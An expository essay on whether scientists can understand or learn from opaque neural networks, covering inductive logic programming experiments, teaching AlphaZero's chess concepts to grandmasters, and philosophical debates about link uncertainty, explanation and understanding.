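Suppose a program is trained on pairs of numbers and their distances. It meets the weak standard if its errors on new pairs go down, and the strong standard if it can produce the formula abs(x₁ − x₂). It meets the ultra-strong standard if people who read the formula do better on new pairs than people who have only seen examples such as (3, 1) → 2. They might not do better on a problem this easy, because many people would spot the rule without the formula. Whether a program meets the ultra-strong standard therefore also depends on the learners and the problem.

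Ordinary neural networks meet only the weak standard. In 2018, Stephen Muggleton and colleagues tested the other standards with inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that account for examples. Scientists had already used it in drug design. King describes work from 1992 that related the structure of variants of the antibiotic trimethoprim to how they bind to an enzyme.

In their first experiment, Muggleton and colleagues tested how well people could apply rules of this kind. Rules were harder to apply when they were long or had unnamed parts. For example, a program might learn that X is a grandparent of Y if X is p1 of Z and Z is p1 of Y. The reader has to work out that p1 means "parent". A neuron that combines absence, study and grades into an unnamed quantity presents the same difficulty.

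In the second experiment, people could not learn a relation from examples, but they could apply it correctly when given the rule that the program had found. So people can understand some relations that they fail to discover, once the relations are stated. This is the best reason to hope that people can learn from machines in general, although the experiment tested only a short logical rule and not anything extracted from a network.

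A machine's rule can also make people worse at a task. In 2021, Lun Ai, Muggleton and colleagues had people learn simple two-player games with or without a rule that a program had learned. Compared with practice alone, people played better when the rule was short enough and saved them enough mental work, and worse when it did not meet these conditions. A correct explanation that people can't easily carry out may do harm, as the eight visible coefficients did.

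### Concepts that people lack

A person can state a rule only in concepts that other people have or can acquire. In *Machine Learning Discoveries and Scientific Understanding in Particle Physics*, Boge and de Regt consider the possibility that a network will use a concept physicists do not have. They describe networks that Raban Iten and colleagues forced to pass their information through a layer of only a few neurons. One, trained to predict a pendulum's swing, came to represent the two constants in its equation of motion. Another learned to predict where the Sun and planets appear from the Earth, and came to represent the planets' positions as angles around the Sun.

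The researchers could recognise these quantities because they knew what to look for. If the network had represented something unfamiliar, the same plots would have shown a number that varied for no obvious reason. Boge and de Regt also cite evidence that image networks rely on patterns that people do not notice. A little noise can destroy these patterns, but they still help the networks classify new images. Some of what networks use may therefore be very hard for people to learn.

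### Teaching grandmasters from AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. According to *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, its network nevertheless represents many concepts that human players use. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that human players do not use and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

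They assumed that a concept is a direction in the network's activity. To choose a move, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations, so for each position the researchers could compare the line it preferred with worse lines that it had considered. They looked for a direction v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t,

where z⁺ₜ is the network's activity along the preferred line and z⁻ₜ its activity along a worse one. As a toy case, let two neurons have the values (2, 1) and then (3, 1) along the preferred line, and (1, 1) and then (1, 2) along the other. The direction (1, 0) works, because the first neuron is more active on the preferred line at both steps. (For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.) The real layers had thousands of neurons.

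Most directions found in this way are familiar or useless, so the researchers filtered them:

1. They took positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program, one somewhat stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. This favoured ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in its training.
2. They checked whether each concept could be taught to another program. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions that illustrated the concept. It trained on some of these positions and took a test on others. This step removed 97.6% of the concepts.
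3. They measured how well each remaining direction could be built from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in human games, and kept it only if AlphaZero's games did better. This removed a further 27.1%.

Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would survive the last two steps.

The four grandmasters all held or had held world championship titles. Each worked on three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept. They first chose a move in every puzzle, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts to them. A move counted as correct if AlphaZero would have played it.

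| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 9 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | 22 |

One of the concepts involved improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. In a puzzle from the first round, the grandmaster immediately put a bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero first moves the bishop two squares further, which provokes the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then retreats it to the square the grandmaster chose. The advanced pawn leaves the enemy king exposed, so in one continuation AlphaZero can sacrifice its queen four moves later and still have the better position. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose. This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on the concept before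 studying it and two of four afterwards.

The gains are encouraging, but the evidence for them is weaker than the table suggests. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would be rises about 5% of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but given that many rises and falls, the standard error must be at least about 0.3. They call the study a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would need a larger one.

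The study also lacked a human control group. When the student was a program, the researchers compared it with one trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and the program taught with a concept's own positions improved much more. No grandmaster studied random positions, so the grandmasters' scores may have risen partly because they had learned to expect strange, quiet moves, whatever the concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that players at this level look for such moves anyway. Since the grandmasters worked on different concepts, the researchers could easily have also tested each one on the concepts taught to someone else. Michie's ultra-strong standard requires a comparison of this sort, with people who have seen the data but not the lesson.

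The scores may also not reflect everything the players learned. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), reports that in the final round the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their written comments and then chose another. A player who sees the point of a move but follows an old habit has understood something that the score leaves out, which is a difficulty for the view that understanding shows in success. The same version describes a player who, on a concept about preferring space to material, found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but missed it on a new puzzle afterwards.

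It is unclear what kind of understanding the successful players gained. Schut and colleagues admit that it may not be obvious what the puzzles for one concept have in common, and they describe the concepts only tentatively. A grandmaster who finds the right move but can't say what links it to the others is like the experienced forecaster. The players' comments suggest they understood more than that, since they often explained why a particular move was good, but such an explanation is not yet a general rule they could apply to the next position.

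### From chess to science

Been Kim of Google DeepMind, one of the researchers behind the study, has shifted from explaining networks in existing human terms to teaching people what the networks have learned. Newsroom America summarises Grace Huckins's account of this work, published in MIT Technology Review on 30 November 2026. Kim draws on an idea from theories of teaching, that people learn best just beyond what they can do alone. She also feels a personal urgency because she wants the next generation, including her own young children, to be able to become experts and have the satisfaction of understanding something deeply.

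Huckins's article raises doubts about applying the method to science, where there is no obvious equivalent of a chess puzzle. Scientists would probably also be dissatisfied with a skill they could not explain to colleagues. Kim accepts that there is no guarantee of learning anything from complex scientific networks but thinks it is worth trying.

The lack of puzzles may be less of an obstacle than it seems, since chemists learn to plan a synthesis by practising on molecules with known routes, and radiologists learn from scans with confirmed diagnoses. The need to explain is a harder problem. A chess player needs only a good move and can test it by playing on, but a biologist who has acquired a feeling for which proteins will bind still has to persuade others, who will ask for a reason.

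### Tests for a machine that teaches

Krenn and colleagues propose a test for whether a machine has scientific understanding that it can pass on. A student learns a theory from a teacher, who may be a person or a machine. A referee then questions the student and the teacher separately about the theory's consequences in various settings. The teacher passes if the explanations are not trivial and the referee can't tell which of the two explains better.

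Even someone who doubts that machines understand anything can use this test, because it measures what the student has gained. But because it compares the student with the teacher, a mediocre teacher with an equally mediocre student would look as good as an excellent pair, unless the referee also has a standard for the quality of the answers.

In 2024, Kristian Barman and colleagues, including de Regt, proposed a benchmark that could supply such a standard. People and machines would answer the same questions, at three levels. For the metal rod, a factual question might be which end is hotter. An explanatory question might be why heat flows faster when the temperature difference is greater. A question about changed circumstances might be what would happen to the flow if the rod were twice as long (it would halve). Questions about changed circumstances are the most informative if they are new,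 since a person or a language model may have memorized the answers to familiar ones.

Boge and de Regt present both proposals as ways for physicists to learn concepts that a machine has and they lack. But a referee who also lacks such a concept can hardly judge an explanation that uses it. The referee would have to rely on predictions that an experiment can check, much as Schut and colleagues relied on AlphaZero's moves.

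### The missing participants

None of these experiments tested working scientists on a problem from their own research. The participants were laypeople, students, online workers and four chess players. Many methods have never been tested on people. Páez cites a survey of 117 papers that evaluated counterfactual explanations, only 36 of which included a user study. Scientists use networks on their own problems, as in the work on diabetes and fat cells, but those researchers measured distances in tissue and did not test what they could predict about the network.

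Laypeople are a poor substitute for scientists in these experiments. An expert's knowledge, such as what a hormone does or why a certain brain cell would respond to corners, may make an explanation useful. An expert's expectations may also mislead them about what a network has learned. The apartment experiments, which tested laypeople, could not reveal either effect.

A suitable experiment would need few people. Suppose 20 neuroscientists receive compact models of neurons in the visual cortex. For half of the models they see a description of the internal parts, and for the other half they see only example images and responses. They then predict whether each model's response will rise or fall for a series of altered images. If each person makes 20 predictions with descriptions and 20 without, there will be 400 of each kind. An increase in accuracy from 60% without descriptions to 75% with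 them would be more than four times its standard error, or somewhat less if some people are consistently better than others. The same neuroscientists could then predict how the real neurons will respond, to test whether they had learned anything about the brain.

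## Whether scientists need to understand the model at all

A neuroscientist might learn something about the brain from a model without being able to predict how the model will respond to new images. Philosophers disagree about how much scientists can learn from a model they don't understand in this sense. Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that the main obstacle to understanding a phenomenon with a neural network is link uncertainty rather than the network's opacity. Link uncertainty is a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon.

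### The argument from link uncertainty

Sullivan begins with a model that anyone can understand, Thomas Schelling's checkerboard model of segregation. Two kinds of coin stand for two groups of people. A coin stays where it is if at least 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind, and otherwise moves to the nearest empty square. With eight neighbours, a coin needs at least three of its own kind to stay. After enough moves the board is segregated, even though the rule lets a coin stay where its own kind is in the minority.

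The model gives what philosophers call a how-possibly explanation, since it shows how mild preferences alone could produce segregation. It does not show that they did so in any real city. Nobody had evidence of that when Schelling introduced the model, and tests in the early 1990s gave the idea only limited support. The model was equally clear before and after those tests. According to Sullivan, people came to understand real segregation better because of the new evidence.

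Sullivan also argues that not knowing how part of a model works is often harmless. A climate program may need to calculate factorials, such as 4! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24. It can keep a running product (1, 2, 6, 24), or set up the whole chain of multiplications first, then work back through it. A climate scientist doesn't need to know which method it uses. Justin (2024), in *Deep Learning in Science*, adds the example of a programmer who recreates Schelling's model with a ready-made function that checks a coin's neighbours. The programmer knows what the function does but not how it works, and can still plausibly claim to understand the model.

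Sullivan accepts that people would learn little from a model if they knew only its inputs and outputs. Sullivan's argument therefore assumes that scientists know more than this about trained networks. Sullivan thinks they do, because modellers know how they trained and tested a network, and because saliency maps show roughly what it relies on.

Sullivan then compares three networks that are equally opaque but differ in link uncertainty:

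- A network from 2017 recognises melanoma, a skin cancer, in photographs. Doctors already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance indicates whether it is cancerous, so link uncertainty is low, at least for the white skin that most of the training images showed.
- Deep Patient, from 2016, learned from the medical records of about 700,000 people to predict 78 medical problems. It did well on schizophrenia, which doctors find hard to predict, but badly on diabetes without complications. Its developers suspect that this is because doctors often test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so the fact that a patient had the test reveals little. The network apparently relied partly on doctors' decisions to order tests. Link uncertainty is therefore higher.
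- A network from 2018 used photographs from dating websites to distinguish gay from straight people. With five photographs of each person, its AUC was 0.91 for men and 0.83 for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence sexual orientation, and with it the shape of the face. But the network also used grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, which have nothing to do with those hormones. Link uncertainty is so high that the network does not help anyone understand the origins of sexual orientation.

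Since the networks are equally opaque, Sullivan concludes that something other than opacity must explain why they provide different amounts of understanding. This is correct, but it doesn't show that opacity is harmless. Someone who gives three plants the same amount of water and different amounts of light may learn that light matters, but not whether water does. Testing whether opacity matters would require comparing networks that are equally well supported by evidence but differ in opacity.

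Sullivan's assumption about saliency maps is also doubtful. Some maps hardly change when researchers randomize the network's weights, and even a good map shows only where in an image the evidence is, not how the network uses it.

### Weak and strong understanding

Räz and Beisbart reply that a trained network differs from a program that computes factorials. Anyone can state in a sentence what the factorial program computes, even without knowing how it does so, but nobody can do this for a network that reads handwritten digits. The network takes images of 28 × 28 pixels, so even if each pixel could only be black or white, there would be 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, possible images. People can label a small sample of these, but they have no short rule for the rest. The modeller therefore lacks functional transparency as well as knowledge of the details.

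Räz and Beisbart also ask what Sullivan means by understanding. In Justin's summary, they find three benefits in Sullivan's examples: accurate predictions, how-possibly explanations and hints about what to investigate next. If these are enough for understanding, opaque networks provide it, but few people would dispute such a weak claim. In a stronger sense, understanding a phenomenon requires something close to its actual explanation, and none of the three benefits amounts to that.

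They doubt that Deep Patient provides even a how-possibly explanation. Schelling's model describes a way a city could become segregated. Deep Patient shows that one can predict schizophrenia from medical records, but it doesn't describe any way schizophrenia could arise.

There is also a middle ground, which philosophers call objectual understanding: grasping how the things in a domain are connected, whether or not one can explain the connections. A doctor who learned from Deep Patient which illnesses tend to precede which others would have some of this understanding.

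Sullivan could reply that if a network relies on doctors' test orders, that is link uncertainty, not opacity. Räz and Beisbart answer that the two are not independent. To judge whether Deep Patient tracks the causes of diabetes, its developers had to work out what it was using, which is part of understanding the network. Räz and Beisbart seem right about causal claims, but the link can be tested separately for claims about accuracy. Doctors can compare the melanoma network's classifications with biopsies without knowing how it works internally, though this shows only how often it is right.

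### What a weather forecast leaves out

Beisbart's five conditions for understanding why something happened make the strong sense precise. The scientist must have an explanation, the explanation must be roughly correct, and the scientist must accept it, be justified in accepting it and be able to draw inferences from it. Beisbart drew these conditions from what existing theories of understanding have in common. The explanation must also contain nothing irrelevant and meet a further requirement, such as including a law of nature, a cause or a mechanism.

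The philosopher Alison Hills has listed six abilities that understanding why requires. Suppose a thunderstorm broke out on Wednesday evening because warm, moist air near the ground lay beneath much colder air. Someone who understands this can

1. follow the explanation when another person gives it;
2. give it in their own words;
3. infer from the state of the air that a storm was likely;
4. infer what would probably have happened if the air had been drier;
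5. give the right explanation when told about the storm;
6. give the right explanation for a slightly different event, such as a light shower.

Now suppose that a forecaster has trained a network like those from 2021, which predicted the weather almost as well as a leading conventional model. These networks receive the values of a few variables across the globe at two recent times, with some information about terrain and sunlight, and output the values for the next two times. The forecaster's network correctly predicts the storm. Its calculation amounts to this argument:

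- On Tuesday the atmosphere was in state x.
- Wednesday's state depends on Tuesday's in the way that the network's function f specifies.
- So on Wednesday the atmosphere was in state f(x).

The second premise doesn't state a law or name a cause. It might be possible to break it down into premises that do, but the forecaster doesn't know. Like the network, a conventional simulation turns one state into the next, but its builders based it on the Navier–Stokes equations for moving fluids, which also explain the behaviour of many other systems. The network's argument also contains irrelevant information, since f(x) describes the temperature on the far side of the world as well as the storm.

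| Condition | Conventional simulation | Network |
|---|---|---|
| An explanation | Yes, from the laws of fluid motion | Unknown |
| Correctness | Roughly correct | The forecast is correct, but nobody can check an explanation that nobody has stated |
| Acceptance | Yes | The forecaster can accept only that the network contains an explanation |
| Justification | Evidence for the laws, and past forecasts | Past forecasts only |
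| Inferences | Yes, for people who know the laws | Only by running the network, or by habit |

Beisbart compares the forecaster's position on acceptance to that of someone who trusts that Berta knows where the party is but doesn't know where it is themselves. Such trust can be reasonable, but it isn't enough to find the party.

The forecaster can easily make the air drier in the input and run the network again, which may seem to show Hills's fourth ability. Beisbart objects that the forecaster and the network would then be drawing the inference together, whereas the question was what the forecaster understands. With long practice the forecaster might anticipate the network's outputs without running it, but Beisbart counts this as objectual understanding at most, because the anticipations would not come from an explanation.

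This case also counts against Sullivan. After years of accurate forecasts, the forecaster could have excellent evidence that the network tracks the weather and still be unable to say why there was a storm on Wednesday.

Beisbart is more optimistic about studies that run a model many times. Benedikt Knüsel and Christoph Baumberger describe a random forest trained on monthly global temperatures and on the factors that heat or cool the planet. The forest reproduced the observed warming only when the human contribution was included. This supports the conclusion that people caused at least part of the warming, and nobody had to read the forest's decision rules to reach it.

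The method works only if the model responds correctly to the change and leaves out no other relevant cause. If some omitted cause had risen along with human emissions, the forest's estimate of the emissions' effect might have included the effect of that cause. Climate scientists can largely rule this out because they already know a lot about what warms the planet. They also know from physics how greenhouse gases trap heat, which they could not have learned from the forest.

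### Discovery and justification

Philosophers of science have long distinguished the context of discovery, in which scientists come up with a claim, from the context of justification, in which they show that it is true. Duede argues that opacity matters only in the context of justification. If a network merely suggests a hypothesis and scientists then establish it by other means, no one has to justify the network's output.

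Duede's clearest example comes from the mathematics of knots. A knot is a closed loop in space, and an invariant is a quantity that stays the same however one bends the loop without cutting it. Some invariants are algebraic, such as the signature, which is a whole number. Others describe the geometry of the space around the knot. Mathematicians had imagined the two kinds were connected but had no specific conjecture to prove.

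In 2021, Alex Davies and colleagues trained a network to predict the signature from the geometric invariants. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for chance, so there was probably a connection to find. They then used gradients to see which inputs mattered most, and three stood out. From these, the mathematicians defined a new quantity, the natural slope, and conjectured how it was related to the signature. They found knots that violated their first version, revised it and proved that for every knot of a certain large class (the hyperbolic knots),

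|2σ − slope| ≤ c × V / r³.

Here σ is the signature, c is a constant, V is the volume of the space around the knot, and r is small if that space has a very narrow part. So the slope must be close to twice the signature unless the volume is large or the space is very narrow somewhere.

The proof doesn't mention the network, so a mathematician who distrusted it entirely could still check each step. Duede adds that even the gradients only saved time, because the researchers could have found the important inputs by trying different combinations. As with the fat cells in the diabetes study, people used the network to decide where to look.

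The example supports Duede's claim about knowledge, but it doesn't show that people can understand something *with* an opaque network in Räz and Beisbart's strong sense, because the mathematicians' understanding comes from the proof. Mathematics also suits this approach unusually well, since a proof settles the matter completely.

Scientists often have no independent check for each output. Duede mentions protein folding as a field in which scientists treat a network's outputs as findings in their own right. Biologists can determine the shape of one protein in the laboratory, but they can't do this for 200 million, so for most of them they have to rely on the network's past accuracy. Duede thinks this falls short of the standard in most disciplines. This standard seems too strict for forecasts, which people judge mainly by how often they come true. It is more plausible for a claim about how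 a protein works, where one wrong shape could mislead years of research.

### Whether understanding must rest on truths

Chirimuuta argues that neuroscientists lost understanding when they adopted neural networks, which implies that their older models gave them some. But those models were partly false. The population vector algorithm, for instance, assumes that neurons' preferred directions are evenly spread, which they are not. If only true models gave understanding, neuroscientists would have lost little understanding by giving this one up.

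Chirimuuta therefore sides with de Regt, Catherine Elgin and Angela Potochnik, who hold that a false model can give understanding if it is simple enough to reason with. The ideal gas law is an example. On this view, a simple but false model may give more understanding than an accurate description that nobody can follow.

Kareem Khalifa objects that how well people understand why something happens depends on how close they come to knowing a correct explanation. Nobody can know a falsehood, so an easy but false model helps people understand only as far as it leads them to something true. Khalifa could say that the population vector algorithm helps neuroscientists through its roughly true claim that a neuron fires faster for movements near its preferred direction, and that assuming an even spread of preferred directions only makes the sum easier.

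Around 1800, many physicists thought that heat was a fluid called caloric, which flows from hot bodies to cold ones. Their theory passes de Regt's test, because they could predict without calculation that heat would flow faster along a metal rod if its ends differed more in temperature. But caloric does not exist, and the theory made it hard to explain why someone can keep producing heat by rubbing two pieces of metal together, since the metal should run out of caloric.

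De Regt's side can say that these physicists understood conduction to some degree. For Khalifa, they understood it only to the extent that their explanation was close to the correct one, and it was wrong about what heat is. The two sides can agree on what the physicists could predict, and much of the dispute is about whether to call that ability understanding. Beisbart leaves the question open, allowing highly idealised explanations and excluding only those that are wrong in every respect.

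The debate matters most for a network once someone has extracted a readable account from it. The account may be easy to reason with and still be as wrong about the world as the caloric theory of heat, and only further experiments can reveal the error. Even those who think falsehoods can give understanding require the account to fit the evidence.

### Which purposes need an intelligible model

How much scientists need to understand a model depends on what they use it for. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* sorts physicists' aims by how much each aim requires that people can follow the model's workings, and how much it requires that they can connect the model to existing knowledge.

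An emulator is a network that imitates a slow simulation, such as one of galaxy formation, and gives nearly the same results much faster. Physicists have little need to understand how the network works internally, because they already know which laws the simulation contains and can look for explanations there. They do need to find out where the emulator stops matching the simulation. For example, an emulator trained on simulations of a metal rod below 100 °C might be badly wrong at 500 °C, where the simulation still works.

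If the goal is only a high score on a benchmark, intelligibility matters even less, but the score may not reflect what physicists want. A table listing every recorded input with its correct output would score perfectly on those records and predict nothing else. In particle physics, networks that classify collisions more accurately often improve the final measurement much less than one would expect from their scores.

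A claim to have discovered something new about nature needs both kinds of intelligibility. The paper imagines that symbolic regression on gravitational data produces

V(r) = −GMm/r + α/r³,

which is Newton's formula for the gravitational energy of two bodies with an extra term. A physicist before general relativity could have blamed the program for not penalising complexity enough, distrusted the result or concluded that Newton's theory was incomplete. To choose between these, the physicist would have to be able to read the formula and compare it with what was already known. (General relativity does add a term of this form to the energy of an orbiting body.) An opaque network with the same accuracy would not have raised the question.

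Combining this with the cases from Beisbart and Duede gives a rough ranking:

| Purpose | What scientists must know | Can the network stay opaque? |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting hypotheses | How to test the suggestions by other means | Yes |
| Emulating a known simulation | Where the network's outputs match the simulation's | Yes |
| Forecasting | How often it is wrong, and in what conditions | Yes, in conditions like those already tested |
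| Identifying a cause | That it responds correctly to changes and omits no relevant cause | Largely, if scientists know the subject well |
| Claiming to have found a mechanism in the network | What its parts compute and what they correspond to in the world | No |

The paper goes further, holding that every scientific purpose requires at least some intelligibility of one kind or the other. Otherwise, it argues, scientists would be content with an unknown model that a stranger handed them. But this requirement is easy to meet. The paper describes AlphaFold as extremely difficult to interpret but still anchored in biochemistry, because its design uses the fact that parts of a protein that lie close together tend to have related histories of mutation. A biologist can know this without knowing how changing one part of a protein will alter the shape that AlphaFold predicts.

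### Whether prediction and control are enough

According to Newsroom America, Mario Krenn expects that computers will fairly soon produce solutions physicists cannot understand, and he calls this unacceptable because the whole goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles.

Spektrum's *KI entwirft Experimente, die kein Mensch mehr versteht* ("AI designs experiments that no human understands any more") reports that an AI model found a better design for gravitational-wave detectors, but that nobody understands why it works. Here the solution itself is unintelligible to people, but physicists can still calculate what the detector will do because it consists of lasers, mirrors and other parts whose physics is well known.

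Krenn's argument depends on what physics is for, and an instrumentalist can reject it. A more sensitive detector would pick up more collisions between black holes, and astronomers could learn from these without understanding the arrangement of its mirrors. Medicine has often worked this way. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years, and patients benefited from it, before John Vane showed in 1971 how it relieves pain and inflammation.

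Some people might also stop distinguishing between reproducing a phenomenon and explaining it. Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell suggested in 1996 that asking for an explanation may one day mean asking for a simulation that produces the phenomenon. Beisbart replies that explanation would then no longer be a distinct achievement. The distinction is worth keeping because the forecasting network can reproduce Wednesday's storm without showing anyone why it happened.

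Scientists have a good case for settling for prediction and control where they can keep checking the results and mistakes do little harm. The case is weaker in conditions that no one has yet observed. A network trained on the weather of the past forty years may become less reliable as the climate warms, and scientists can't tell from its past accuracy by how much. A conventional model may fail too, but its builders know which parts rest on general laws and which they adjusted to fit past weather, so they have some idea which parts to doubt first. Even someone who cares only about good forecasts therefore has a reason to want a model that people can partly understand.
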